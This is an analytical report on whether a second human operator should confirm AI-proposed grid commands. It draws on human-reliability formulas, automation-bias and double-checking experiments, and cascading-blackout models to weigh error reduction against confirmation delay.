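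The second person needs to be able to judge the command. After a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings aircraft in 2015, many airlines required two people in the cockpit at all times, so a cabin attendant filled in when a pilot left. An attendant might stop a pilot from locking out a colleague but is unlikely to spot a wrong instrument setting, and German airlines had dropped the rule by 2017. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, a copy of a NIST control on changes to computer systems, says both approvers should have the skill to judge the change and are accountable for it. For a grid command, the second person should therefore be a certified operator who knows the area.

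A certified operator at another control centre could serve as the second operator remotely. Distance might help, because the remote operator would not hear the conversation in the room or see how confident the first operator looks. The remote operator would still need the live measurements and outage records, and a copy of the first operator's screen would contain the same errors.

Remote access gives attackers another way in. NIST adds authentication of remote commands to its controls for moderate- and high-impact industrial systems, because an unauthorised command could injure people or destroy equipment. It also says every system should be able to cut off remote access. Where remote connections can't be monitored automatically, it suggests that someone at the site telephone the remote person instead. A company could also restrict the remote login to approving and rejecting commands, so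 that someone who stole it could not start one.

A grid fault may also cut the communication link. If the local operator loses contact with the remote operator, they should treat this like any other missing confirmation and move to the fallback. Companies should practise this case, particularly if their night staffing depends on the remote operator.

### An AI as the second checker

One operator and one AI system do not count as two operators under the definition of two-operator confirmation, even in a small control room. NIST's dual authorization likewise calls for two authorised individuals. An AI holds no operator's certificate and cannot be held accountable for a decision afterwards. If an AI proposes a command and one operator approves it, only one person has checked it, regardless of how many programs have also done so.

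The second confirmation comes from a human operator for practical as well as formal reasons. If a transformer outage is missing from the records, a second AI that reads the same records will miss it too, whereas an operator can phone the repair crew. Software with its own measurements and records could also do some of this independent checking, and it would check every proposal equally thoroughly at any hour.

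A grid company can let such software block a command but not supply an approval. If the software flags a problem, the operators recheck the command, and if it finds nothing wrong, they still need both human approvals. Operators should be able to overrule the software, or a false alarm could prevent them from acting in an emergency.

The second operator also shouldn't ask the AI to explain its proposal until he has reached his own verdict. A fluent explanation may persuade him, and the log would then show two human approvals that are both based on the same software's reasoning.

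## How much error a second operator removes

A second approval adds little if it is based on the same reasoning as the first. Nuclear safety analysts have had formulas for this effect since 1983. The second person may stop anywhere from none to nearly all of the first person's errors, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. In experiments, the proportion stopped has usually been closer to none.

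### Five levels of dependence

A human error probability is the estimated chance that a person gets a given task wrong under given conditions. Suppose two operators check a faulty command, and each has a 1 per cent chance of approving it. If their errors are independent, the chance that both approve it is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

But the two operators read the same screens, had the same training and trust each other, so one operator's error makes the other's more likely. Analysts call this dependence. In a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants, Swain and Guttmann set out THERP (the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which sorts dependence into five levels. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) restates the formulas. In the table, N is the second person's error probability when working independently, and the last three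 columns assume N is 0.01 for both people.

| Dependence | Second person's error probability after the first has erred | Value | Chance that both err | Share of the first person's errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 94% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 85% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 | About 50% |
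| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | None |

Under the formula for low dependence, the second person is certain to repeat the mistake in one case out of 20 and errs at their usual rate in the other 19. The share of cases in which they are certain to repeat it rises to one in seven at moderate dependence and one in two at high dependence.

A more skilful second operator therefore helps less than one might expect. If training cuts his own error probability from 0.01 to 0.001, his chance of repeating the first operator's mistake at high dependence falls only from 50.5 to about 50 per cent. If the company instead reduces the dependence from high to low without changing his skill, that chance falls to 6 per cent.

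The percentages behind the formulas are weak. Yang and Park report that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them once data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. To estimate dependence from data, the formulas can be turned round:

a = (c − N) / (1 − N)

Here c is the share of first errors that were followed by a second error, and a is the degree of dependence, which is 5 per cent at THERP's low level, 14 per cent at moderate and 50 per cent at high. Yang and Park applied this method to students who started up a simulated reactor, and found dependence of 20 to 100 per cent in the eight pairs of actions they list. Each estimate rests on one or two joint failures in at most 16 runs, and the list includes only pairs that failed together at least once, which pushes the figures up. These results are a reason to distrust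 THERP's low values, but they can't show how strongly two operators influence each other, because each pair consisted of successive actions by one person.

### Good commands that get blocked

A second operator can also refuse a command that should have gone ahead. If each operator wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good commands, and does so independently of the other, 95 per cent of good commands go ahead with one operator and 90.25 per cent (0.95 × 0.95) with two.

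Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad, and each operator misses 30 per cent of the bad ones. That miss rate is invented, but it is closer than 1 per cent to the rates in the experiments below. The last column applies high dependence to wrong refusals as well as missed errors.

| | One operator | Two, zero dependence | Two, high dependence |
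|---|---|---|---|
| Bad commands approved, out of 20 | 6 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Good commands blocked, out of 980 | 49 | 96 | 72 |

With zero dependence, the second operator stops about four more bad commands and blocks about 47 more good ones. High dependence halves both numbers. In either case, the second operator blocks 11 good commands for every extra bad one stopped, and the check takes the same time.

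As the AI improves, the second operator blocks more good commands for each extra bad one he stops. If only two proposals in 1,000 are bad, he blocks about 113 good commands for each extra bad one. Requiring his signature is then worthwhile only for commands that could do far more harm than a refusal would, such as a switching step that might split the grid. It probably isn't worthwhile for small redispatch steps.

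If a supervisor settles disagreements between the two operators, most good commands that the second operator wrongly refuses will still go out after a delay. During a cascading failure, however, a command that arrives too late is no more useful than a blocked one.

### One person checking a machine

Automation bias causes omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the software's advice even though other instruments contradict it.

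In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students on a simple flight simulation. The students kept a symbol on a moving target, reported landmarks on a map and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and the map never did.

On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

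Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid improved their results when it was right but made them much worse when it was wrong, and an approval gate exists to catch the cases where it is wrong.

People who inspect a robot's work show a similar pattern. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering. Some worked alone, and others double-checked pictures on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect in the first 240 pictures but missed five defects in the last 80. On average, the students working alone found 4.23 of those five defects, and the students checking the robot found 3.30.

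Both groups seemed to work equally hard. They spent about the same time on each picture and uncovered about the same area, roughly 90 per cent of it. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the people checking after the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. If so, a control room's log of how long an operator kept a proposal open, or which screens she consulted, will not show whether she judged the proposal.

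The study had only 42 usable participants, and the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, so it needs repeating. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and the human checker found another 3.3, so together they found about 98 per cent, provided the checker left the correct marks in place. People working alone found about 80 per cent. A manager who looked only at the combined total would see a great success and could fail to notice that the checker let through a third of the robot's mistakes.

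### Two people checking a machine

A second experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), compared students working alone with students working in pairs, using the same kind of flight simulation and the same imperfect aid. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and also had multiplication problems to solve, in place of a real co-pilot's other duties.

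Across all conditions, participants made on average 1.85 of the six possible omission errors and 3.25 of the six possible commission errors. Working in pairs rather than alone made no significant difference to either figure.

This is strong evidence against relying on a colleague's presence, but not a direct test of two-operator confirmation. The pilot could act without the co-pilot's agreement, and the co-pilot never had to give a judgment. The setup was like a control room where two people can see the same alarm screen but one is busy with paperwork.

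Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin, suspected that pairs do so poorly because of social loafing, in which people make less effort on a task when they share responsibility for it. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, they gave 36 participants three jobs in a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One job was to check 144 diagnoses by an automated system against raw data such as temperature and pressure. Some participants did this alone. The others were told that a partner would check the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

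| | Diagnoses fully checked | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 | 32 |
| One member of a pair | 85 | 59 |
| Both members of a pair together | 125 | 19 |
| Two people who each check as much as a person alone (calculated) | 137 | 7 |

The last row is an estimate based on the first. A person alone left 22 per cent of the diagnoses unchecked, so two such people, checking independently, would both skip about 5 per cent, or seven diagnoses. The pairs skipped 19 because each member checked fewer diagnoses than a person working alone. Duplicated work doesn't explain the gap, since two people who each checked 85 diagnoses at random would have covered 119 between them, and the pairs covered slightly more.

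Cymek, Jahn and Manzey conclude that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person. Their results could be read more favourably, since pairs left 40 per cent fewer diagnoses unchecked than a person alone did. But with so few participants, that difference could be due to chance. Most of it came from the first eight minutes, after which people working alone began to check more and members of pairs checked slightly less, so it may not last through a control room shift of about 12 hours. Because the automation never failed, the experiment measured effort rather than missed errors.

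In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) added failures for participants to find. Members of pairs who expected only a team evaluation made fewer checks and found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, the two members' results were no better than those of one person working alone.

Whether a loss of that size cancels the benefit depends on how good a single person is. If a person alone finds a share p of the failures, and each member of a pair finds a quarter less, two independent members together find:

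1 − (1 − 0.75p)²

When p is 60 per cent, the pair finds 70 per cent, so the second person still helps. The pair and a single operator do equally well when p is about 89 per cent. When p is 95 per cent, the pair finds only 92 per cent and does worse than one person. Loafing is therefore most damaging where operators are good at the task. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by Sagan in which each additional person makes everyone about 15 per cent less reliable. Two or three people still do better than one, but larger crews do worse.

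In all these experiments the pairs worked side by side, but in a control room the second operator often receives a command that a colleague has already approved. Cymek and Manzey studied this arrangement in 2022 by having two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. According to Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, the second person could see how well the first was doing. When the first made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. A second operator who has watched a reliable colleague approve hundreds of sound commands is in the same position.

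McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed the research outside healthcare and found nine studies, none of which showed that two people detected more errors than one. Two of the studies concerned aviation and three concerned chemical manufacturing, so the review probably includes some of the experiments above and is not entirely separate evidence. It also shows how little research there is behind such a common practice. Watson and Sides, in *Check Mate*, likewise note that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks without much evidence.

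### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it, so hospitals are the best place to see how two-person confirmation works among trained staff in daily use. Like grid operators, nurses are busy, usually do these tasks correctly, and often can't undo a mistake.

An early clinical trial found that double-checking had a real but small benefit. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines given. This was a 29 per cent reduction, but less than one error per 1,000, and the trial's researchers doubted that it mattered clinically. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies, of which three were of good quality. One of these linked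 double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks.

One explanation is that the second check is often not a separate judgement. Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563, and the nurses did one for 36. For 3,296 others, one nurse told the other something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These rates are high because the researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital rules.

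When the check was optional, the nurses who did one made 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for those who did not. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help because she is unsure gets a more careful answer than one who needs a signature. But the nurses chose whether to check, so other differences between the cases may explain the result.

Staff may treat the check as a formality for understandable reasons. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation of children's wards, calls the process "performative at best". One nurse explained that the dose had not changed for three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An operator who confirms the same overnight switching plan every evening could reason the same way, but the plan may no longer be right after a repair changes the grid.

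*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and colleagues, 2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses in simulations with planted errors. Seven of the 21 pairs that double-checked, with each nurse checking separately, identified an error, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single-checking. Most pairs found none even when they double-checked.

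In a more recent simulation, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs and prepared medicines under both rules. They had 640 opportunities to detect planted errors. With these results, the formula for dependence gives a rough estimate for two people:

| | Errors found with a single check | Errors found with an independent double-check | Estimated dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 49% |
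| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% | 17% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | No benefit to measure |

Across all nurses, a single check missed 33.7 per cent of the errors and a double-check missed 22.3 per cent. If the first nurse in a pair missed as many as a nurse working alone, the second missed 66 per cent of those same errors, compared with the 34 per cent expected if the two nurses' misses were unrelated. That matches THERP's high level of dependence almost exactly. The result for experienced nurses was close to the moderate level.

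Nurses with little experience found fewer errors in pairs than alone, although that difference could be due to chance. They also did noticeably worse as the first of two checkers than when they checked alone, which suggests they relied on the person who would check after them. The estimated dependence therefore includes reduced effort as well as shared mistakes. The combined effect is the relevant one for a grid company deciding whether to require a second signature.

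The hospital evidence applies only partly to control rooms. Checking a medicine mostly means comparing a label and a dose with a prescription. An operator has to predict how a switching step will change the flows across a region, which is harder, so a second person is likely to help less. But an approval gate can hide the first operator's verdict until the second has given his, whereas hospitals can only ask nurses not to discuss their checks, which the nurses in Sydney did anyway.

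The evidence on people who approve commands from an AI system is even thinner. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It finds comparatively strong evidence for assistants that only read data and diagnose faults, and much less for systems that change configurations. It treats research on people and automation in other fields as transferred evidence, which may suggest a good design but does not validate it for an AI agent. The findings from flight simulations, chemical plants and hospital wards should be treated the same way here.

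### Feedback, training and separate judgement

The most promising remedy is to tell each person that someone will assess their checks individually. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, some members of pairs expected individual feedback afterwards. Even before receiving any, each checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so these pairs did better than one person.

Grid companies could reproduce this by planting faulty proposals in simulator sessions and showing each operator her own results. The results should include the good proposals she rejected. If she sees only the errors she missed, the easiest way to improve her score is to reject more proposals, and she will block more good commands.

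Accountability is less certain to work when a company simply announces it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would have to account for their performance, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But that comparison was post hoc, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

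Instructions to verify the software's advice did little in Skitka's crew experiment. Participants who were told they could check the aid against the gauges followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those ordered to check it every time followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Adding the word "Verify" to each message had no effect either. Teaching people about automation bias did help. Students who learned about its two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59 of the six. They still overlooked as many unannounced events as everyone else, so the training would help an operator reject a bad proposal more than notice a problem the AI had missed.

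Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped required checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse or a belief that the risk was low. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode audits increased the number of checks, but the studies of these measures were few and inconsistent, and a recorded check may still not be an independent one. Similarly, 100 per cent compliance with a two-operator rule in a control room shows that the confirmation gate works, but it is little evidence of the operators' judgement.

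A simulated rail control experiment directly supports having the two operators judge separately. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to identify misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it, which supports the suspicion that a grid command is harder to check than a medicine label. The experiment compared two ways of using a pair and did not involve AI advice, so it helps a company decide how to organise a second check but not whether to require one.

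Hiding the verdicts cannot remove all dependence, because some faulty commands are hard for everyone. Suppose that half of the bad proposals are obvious, and each operator misses 2 per cent of them, while the other half are subtle and each operator misses 58 per cent. On average, each misses 30 per cent. If the two never speak, they will both miss:

(0.02² + 0.58²) / 2 = 16.8 per cent

Squaring the average would have predicted 9 per cent. The dependence formula gives 37 per cent for these two operators, even though neither knows what the other thinks.

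Separate information can make the subtle cases easier for at least one of the two operators, as the repair log did for the second operator in the earlier transformer example. The case for separate information rests more on logic than on experiments. Yang and Park offer a little support. They estimated that dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when two actions used different areas of the control screen, but their analysis was preliminary and again looked at one person's successive actions.

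A grid company could measure the dependence between its own operators with the same planted errors it uses for feedback. Suppose that two operators separately review 100 faulty proposals. The first misses 20, and the second misses eight of those 20. If the second misses 20 per cent of faulty proposals overall, the estimate is:

a = (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25

That lies between THERP's moderate and high levels. But eight misses out of 20 is a small sample, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from 19 to 64 per cent. The true dependence could therefore be anything from zero to about 55 per cent, which covers most of THERP's scale. Companies would have to pool the results of many drills to narrow that range. Operators who know that a drill contains planted errors will also probably look harder than they do on an ordinary night shift.

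## Confirmation delay and operator error while failures spread

Drills with planted errors can show how often two operators make the same mistake, but an overloaded line may leave them only a few minutes to check anything. A second check can then delay a correct command until after the next line has tripped, or make both operators hurry and make more mistakes. Grid companies can work out the delay themselves, but they mostly have to rely on methods from nuclear power to estimate the effect of hurrying.

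### A time budget for one command

A command can prevent the next outage only if:

detection + AI computation + first review + second review + execution < time to the next outage

The clock starts when the overload begins, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Execution includes the time the grid takes to respond. The table applies the budget to a switching plan and to load shedding through SCADA, with illustrative durations in minutes:

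| | Switching plan | Load shedding |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 |
| AI computation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First review | 3 | 2 |
| Second review | 3 | 2 |
| Execution | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total, two reviews in turn | 12.5 | 6 |
| Total, one review or two at the same time | 9.5 | 4 |
| Total, no review | 6.5 | 2 |

If the line can carry its overload for 15 minutes, the switching plan can be completed with 2.5 minutes to spare, provided the second operator approves it. When the operators review the plan one after the other, the second gives his verdict 7.5 minutes after the overload began. If he rejects the plan, computing, reviewing and carrying out a new one would take another 11.5 minutes, which is too long. The shift would still have time to shed load, which would take another 5 minutes.

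With a five-minute limit, the switching plan takes too long even without review. Load shedding also takes too long if the two operators review it one after the other, but it can be done with a minute to spare if they review it at the same time. Waiting for the second operator to finish a phone call would use up that minute.

Two simultaneous reviews also take slightly longer than one, because both operators have to finish. If each review is equally likely to take two minutes or four, one operator takes three minutes on average. Two operators take three and a half, because both finish in two minutes only a quarter of the time.

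The time to the next outage is the least certain part of the budget. In Ohio in 2003, the 12.5-minute switching routine would have fit into only two of the four intervals between the main line losses. The operators couldn't have told from the ratings which interval they were in, because the first three lines tripped below their emergency limits.

### How hurry changes the error rate

Analysts of US nuclear plants estimate human error with SPAR-H, short for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk–Human Reliability Analysis. They start from an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis, which includes any thinking or deciding, or 0.001 for a simple action such as pressing a button. They then multiply it by factors for the conditions:

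error probability = starting rate × time factor × stress factor × other factors

The other factors cover complexity, training, procedures, displays, fitness for duty and the way the organisation works. High stress doubles the error probability and extreme stress multiplies it by five. Time can matter far more:

| Time available, compared with time required | Factor |
|---|---|
| Less | Failure is certain |
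| Just enough | 10 |
| Slightly more | 1 |
| Clearly more, up to twice as much | 0.1 |
| More than twice as much | 0.01 |

Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) tell analysts in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* to include any "permissions or concurrences" in the time required. A two-operator rule can therefore move the same emergency into a worse row of the table. In the five-minute load-shedding case, detection, computation and execution take two minutes, which leaves three for judgement. One operator who needs two minutes has one to spare. Two operators who review in turn need four, so they run out of time unless each hurries to finish within a minute and a half.

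Whaley and colleagues allow the tenfold improvement for extra diagnosis time only when more than 30 minutes remain after subtracting the time for the action. The window for restoring N-1 security is 30 minutes, so the improvement never applies here.

Now take an operator under high stress with a normal amount of time. Her error probability is 0.01 × 1 × 2, or 0.02. If a second operator checks her decision and his errors are moderately dependent on hers, the chance that both err is:

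0.02 × (1 + 6 × 0.02) / 7 = 0.0032

If the second check leaves both operators only the minimum time, each one's error probability rises to 0.01 × 10 × 2, or 0.2. The chance that both err becomes:

0.2 × (1 + 6 × 0.2) / 7 = 0.063

Two hurried operators are thus about three times as likely to let the error through as one operator with enough time. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of dependence. Its last column gives the individual error rate at which a hurried pair does no better than one operator with enough time.

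| Dependence | Both err, normal time | Both err, minimum time | Break-even individual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Moderate | 0.0032 | 0.063 | 0.09 |
| High | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

With moderate dependence between the operators, the second check is worthwhile until hurry makes each operator about four and a half times as likely to err. With high dependence, it stops being worthwhile when hurry roughly doubles their error rate. Even two fully independent operators do worse in the minimum time than one unhurried operator.

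The comparison changes if the fault alone leaves only the minimum time. One operator then has an error rate of 0.2, and a colleague who reviews the command at the same time, adding no delay, reduces the joint error rate to 0.063. The harm comes from the delay a second check adds, so a company should try to remove that delay before giving up the check.

These numbers are only a rough guide. The time factor jumps from 1 to 10, while real performance presumably worsens gradually, and Whaley and colleagues warn against relying on precise estimates near such thresholds. An individual rate of 0.2 is also above the range of 0.0001 to 0.1 that they normally expect once an accident has begun. Moderate dependence is an assumption too. They consider dependence likely when the checker and the operator know and trust each other and the checker doesn't use a form, and people on a small shift usually know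 each other.

Practice can reduce the stress factor. Whaley and colleagues rate stress as normal in situations operators expect, even if they feel somewhat anxious, and reserve higher ratings for situations outside their experience or training. An operator who has often practised shedding load might therefore start at 0.01 instead of 0.02.

Delay can cancel the benefit of a second check even if nobody makes more mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI proposals, of which 20 were bad, adding a second operator with high dependence stopped about two more bad commands. If a late command is as harmful as a bad one, the check does more harm than good when the extra wait makes more than about two of the 980 good commands (0.2 per cent) too late. Almost no commands will be late in next-day planning, but many could be in a slow cascade.

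### A cascade model with fallible operators

In 2018, Wang and colleagues included operator error in a model of a spreading blackout. They used the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test grid with 186 lines. The model is a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. The state consists of the number of failed lines, the operators' situation and whether the cascade has stopped. At each step, the cascade either stops or takes out one more line.

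The researchers first ran simulations with operators who always responded correctly, to find the chance that a cascade stops after a given number of failures. They then reduced that chance to allow for human error:

chance of stopping = chance with perfect operators × (1 − b × p)

Here p is the error probability from SPAR-H, and b is the weight of an error at that stage. The model has four levels of operator response. In the table, p follows from the time and stress ratings and the starting rate for diagnosis:

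| Level | Lines lost | Time and stress | p | b | 1 − b × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5, none above 80 MW | Extra time, normal stress | 0.001 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 6 to 10, or the largest between 80 and 500 MW | Normal time, high stress | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 11 to 50, or one of 500 MW or more | Minimum time, extreme stress | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | More than 50 | Too little time | 1 | 0 | 1 |

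The value of 1 at level 4 means the blackout is already so large that errors no longer matter. Wang and colleagues list stress at level 2 as high in their table but as normal in their text. This discrepancy makes little difference, since normal stress would only change 0.95 to 0.975.

The weight b is largest at level 1 because the researchers expected early errors to do the most damage. But p is so small at that level that human error barely changes the result. Human error has by far the largest effect at level 3, although b is much lower there.

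For one group of results, Wang and colleagues assumed that lines could trip at 70 per cent of their nominal capacity and that operators could not shed 30 per cent of the load. Each simulated cascade began with the loss of two lines. When demand was 75 per cent of generating capacity and operators were perfect, the probability of a blackout fell exponentially with its size, so very large blackouts were extremely rare. When they included human error, the distribution had a power-law tail, meaning that the probability fell much more slowly and large blackouts remained a serious risk.

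The model's formula for the middle of a cascade shows why. With these settings, the chance that perfect operators stop the cascade before the next line fails is:

0.6 − (0.4 × 0.75) − (0.5 × 0.3) − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.06

At level 3, human error cuts the chance of stopping the cascade at each step from 0.06 to 0.015 (0.06 × 0.25). A cascade that has taken out 11 lines must continue through 40 such steps to exceed 50 lines. The probability of this is 8 per cent with perfect operators (0.94⁴⁰) and 55 per cent with fallible ones (0.985⁴⁰).

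At 90 per cent demand, the power-law tail of large blackouts appeared even with perfect operators. On a more robust grid, where lines tripped at 90 per cent of capacity and operators could shed almost all the load, large blackouts stayed rare at all three demand levels tested, despite human error. Allowing more load shedding could also offset the effect of human error. Grid companies therefore have reason to put more load on breakers that operators can open remotely, which FirstEnergy lacked in 2003, as well as to improve their checks.

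The size of the human effect depends heavily on how the researchers rated level 3. They multiplied the error rate by ten for minimum time and by another five for extreme stress. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to count the same pressure twice. If lack of time were the only cause of the stress, the stress factor should stay at 1 and p would be 0.1 rather than 0.5. The chance of failures spreading from 11 lines to more than 50 would then be about 12 per cent, not far above the 8 per cent for perfect operators. Operators watching a region go dark may well be under extreme stress for other reasons, but nobody has measured how much this raises their error rate.

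The model has other limits. Wang and colleagues combine all the operators on a shift into one error probability, don't model two-operator confirmation, and assume that nobody restores a tripped line. They estimated the lines' capacities and chose the next line to fail at random from those still in service, although in a real cascade overloaded lines are the most likely to fail. Because the model advances one failure at a time without specifying how many minutes pass between failures, it can't directly show the effect of a two-minute delay.

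A rough extension of the model assumes that the second check changes only p. At level 2, a second operator with normal time would reduce p from 0.02 to 0.0032, raising the model's multiplier from 0.95 to 0.992. If the check left both operators only the minimum time, their joint rate of 0.063 would lower the multiplier to 0.84. The possible loss exceeds the possible gain, but both are small compared with the difference between level 2 and level 3. Acting before the cascade reaches level 3 would therefore matter more than having a second person check.

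In a follow-up study, *Correlating Grid-operators' Performance with Cascading Failures in Smart-Grids*, Shuvro, Das and colleagues (2019) let the error probability rise with the number of failed lines and vary with operators' training and experience. They used three performance factors, with distributions estimated from experiments, and fed the resulting error rates into the earlier Markov chain. They also looked for combinations of factors that were fairly common and likely to produce errors, which could help a company decide what to train for. In the SPAR-H table that Wang and colleagues used, low experience multiplies the error rate by ten and high experience halves it, so a beginner would be 20 times as likely to err as a well-trained operator under the same conditions. That difference is larger than the one a moderately dependent second operator makes in the calculation above.

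All this rests on factors that analysts developed for nuclear plants, and little of the work uses data from grid control rooms. Adams and Murchison, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, wrote that as far as they knew, nobody had applied human reliability analysis to the electric grid, although some of the researchers behind the cascade model had interviewed grid operators for a SPAR-H study in 2015.

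### When a delay is cheap

On a local distribution network, a slow decision often only leaves customers without power a little longer. Bessani, Fanucchi and colleagues (2016) simulated this in *Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution Systems*, using a network of 13 branches and 42 customers. When a branch failed, the operator chose how to reroute power around it, and automatic switches carried out the decision at once. The researchers varied the average decision time and ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 years each.

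| Average decision time | Interruption per customer per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.953 hours |
| 10 minutes | 0.984 hours |
| 20 minutes | 1.014 hours |
| 60 minutes | 1.136 hours |

An hour's delay added 19 per cent to the time customers spent without power. Each extra minute of delay added about 11 seconds a year for the average customer, so a three-minute second check would add about half a minute. Failures in the communication network more than doubled the interruption time, from 0.457 to 0.953 hours, even with instant decisions. On such a grid, a company would gain more from reliable communications than from dropping a second check.

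The harm from delay rose linearly because faults on this small network were too far apart to overlap. Bessani and colleagues expect a chain effect on a large network, where another fault may occur while operators are still deciding about the last one. They also assumed that every decision was the best possible one, so the study doesn't measure the errors a check might prevent, only the harm from delay.

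The result doesn't apply to an overloaded transmission line, where an extra three minutes may do no harm if the line has 15 minutes left but may lead to the loss of another line if it has five.

### When many companies use AI

Delay would be less of a problem if people approved fewer steps, but AI systems that act freely could disturb the grid themselves. RAND, a US research organisation, ran simulations in which performance declined as more "grid operators" gained AI, and called for human oversight. The underlying working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), supports a narrower conclusion, because its "operators" are companies that generate power and companies that manage demand for groups of customers, not control-room staff.

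In the simulation, the companies took turns choosing how much power to produce or consume. Each pursued its own interest, but all lost if supply and demand didn't match. The researchers gave AI to between one and 12 companies of each kind, and ran every setting 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run. They tested four possible advantages of AI separately: more options to choose from, more frequent decisions, fewer communication failures and a stronger tendency to pick the best option.

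Only the wider choice of options made performance slip. Companies without AI could change their output or demand only a little at a time, so their mistakes were small enough for others to offset. Companies with AI could make any change, and when one occasionally chose badly, the swing was too large for the next company to correct. RAND's article adds that companies without AI struggled to understand the others' moves, but the model does not include this difficulty.

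When Tapia and colleagues limited the AI users to small changes as well, the decline no longer occurred. The system settled at a welfare score of about −970,000, compared with −4.5 million in the runs that had gone wrong. The limit still had a drawback, since runs with only a few unrestricted AI users scored about −15,000.

This is weak evidence about real grids. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published model on which they built theirs, and their simulation has no line overloads, no cascades and no people approving decisions. The simulation still gives some support to the earlier suggestion to cap the size of a single automatic step.

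### Actions that have to be automatic

An action needs to be automatic if detection, one proper review and execution together take longer than the fault allows, because approval would come too late. In the load-shedding example, one review brings the total to four minutes, so a fault that allows only three minutes needs an automatic response. In a fast cascade, even the quickest review takes far too long.

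*Reliability analysis of defense plans against slow and fast cascading phenomena* (Panteli, Crossley and Kirschen, 2013) divides the work similarly. Operators matter most in the early, slow stage, and system integrity protection schemes, which resemble the remedial action schemes described earlier, respond to the fast events. These schemes can also fail, so the paper proposes a method to estimate their reliability and another to estimate the effect of a poor early response by operators.

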